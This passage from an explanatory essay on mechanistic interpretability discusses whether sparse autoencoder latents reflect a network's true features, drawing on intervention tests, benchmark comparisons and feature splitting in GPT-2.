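The evidence that latents aren't atomic is weaker than the evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete. The basic directions explained only 55% of the variance among the latents. Similar things can also be described as sums of the same parts without being made of them. A researcher could describe the templates of thousands of neurons as sums of a few standard waveforms, but that wouldn't show that neurons are made of smaller neurons. Leask and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing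 that the basic directions closely resemble latents that smaller autoencoders learn from the network itself. They are unsure whether canonical units exist. The autoencoders they tested didn't find any, but another method might.

The sparse language model gives another reason for doubt. Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary, dense block to imitate the sparse one, and each of its neurons mixed about 150 of the original neurons. If two blocks can do nearly the same job with such different parts, the job alone doesn't determine the parts. The imitation might still contain the original vectors as overlapping directions, but we can't tell from its neurons.

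Researchers have far better access to a network than physiologists have to a brain. They can read every activation without noise, run the same input as often as they like and change any value exactly. The activations alone don't provide known answers, because they are the mixed signal that the autoencoder has to separate. Interventions provide more independent evidence. If changing the activations along a direction has the same effect on the output as changing the recipient's name in the prompt, the direction carries information about that name, regardless of what any autoencoder finds.

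An intervention can show that a direction works without showing that it is the only correct one. The result can also depend on the type of intervention. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with averages in InterpBench, only components of the intended circuit affected the output. When they set activations to zero, other components had an effect too. They note that this may mean the circuits aren't entirely true, though many researchers already consider zeroing unreliable.

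The comparison with neurons may also be unfair to networks. An artificial network's units need no sorting. Its features correspond more closely to what neuroscientists look for after sorting, such as the separate traces of value and surprise in one cell's activity. In *Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), an essay on a sparse method for dividing neural activity into such components, Ba asks whether the components are really the ground truth. Recording from the cell with a pipette could not answer that question. On this view, any search for features, in a brain or a network, lacks a measurement to check its results against.

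Another reply is to stop looking for unique parts and judge a decomposition by how useful it is. Makelov and colleagues designed their control test so that an autoencoder could pass even if its latents were very different from the supervised directions. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and keep the one that suits the task.

Judging autoencoders by their usefulness doesn't necessarily favour them. *AxBench* (2025) reports that even simple baselines outperform them at steering a model. Usefulness is also a poor guide to what a network contains. In one comparison from *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an autoencoder trained on a hundredth of the usual data scored 0.708 on single-latent probing and 0.492 on causal editing, against 0.684 and 0.490 for full training. The paper concludes that autoencoders that behave similarly haven't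 necessarily learned the same features. This may not matter to a researcher who only wants to detect a topic, but it undermines the claim that the network represents the topic with a particular latent.

### Fault of the method or fact about the network

These positions lead to different readings of the same failed test.

| Position | Autoencoder misses a strong, frequent planted direction | Autoencoder divides a known variable among many latents |
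|---|---|---|
| The network has one true list of features | The method is at fault. | Either the method is at fault or the variable isn't on the list. |
| Several lists describe the network equally well | The method is at fault unless other latents together represent the direction. | There may be no fault, because the latents may belong to another valid list. |
| Only usefulness matters | It is a fault if a task needs the direction. | It is a fault if the division makes the latents harder to use. |

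Makelov and colleagues ran into the problem in the last column. The order of the two names has only two values, but their autoencoders often split it across ten or more latents. Each latent was active on a small group of prompts with no obvious meaning, and these groups were mostly separate. Similar latents appeared again more often than chance would predict when the team changed the random seed or the training data, so the split wasn't just an accident of one run. They caution that the split isn't necessarily a failure, because the order of the names may not be part of the best sparse description of the network.

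They also built a toy problem in which the activations came from two clouds of points, so that two latents would be the natural answer. An autoencoder with many suitably placed random latents achieved a lower training loss than one with the ideal two. This held for any strength of the L1 penalty, even with unlimited data. The training objective can favor splitting even when the data contain only two groups, which makes the method a likely cause of the splitting in GPT-2 as well. Planting an artificial two-valued variable in GPT-2's activations would test this more directly. If autoencoders split that variable too, researchers could no longer treat the many latents for name order as evidence that the network itself divides name order.
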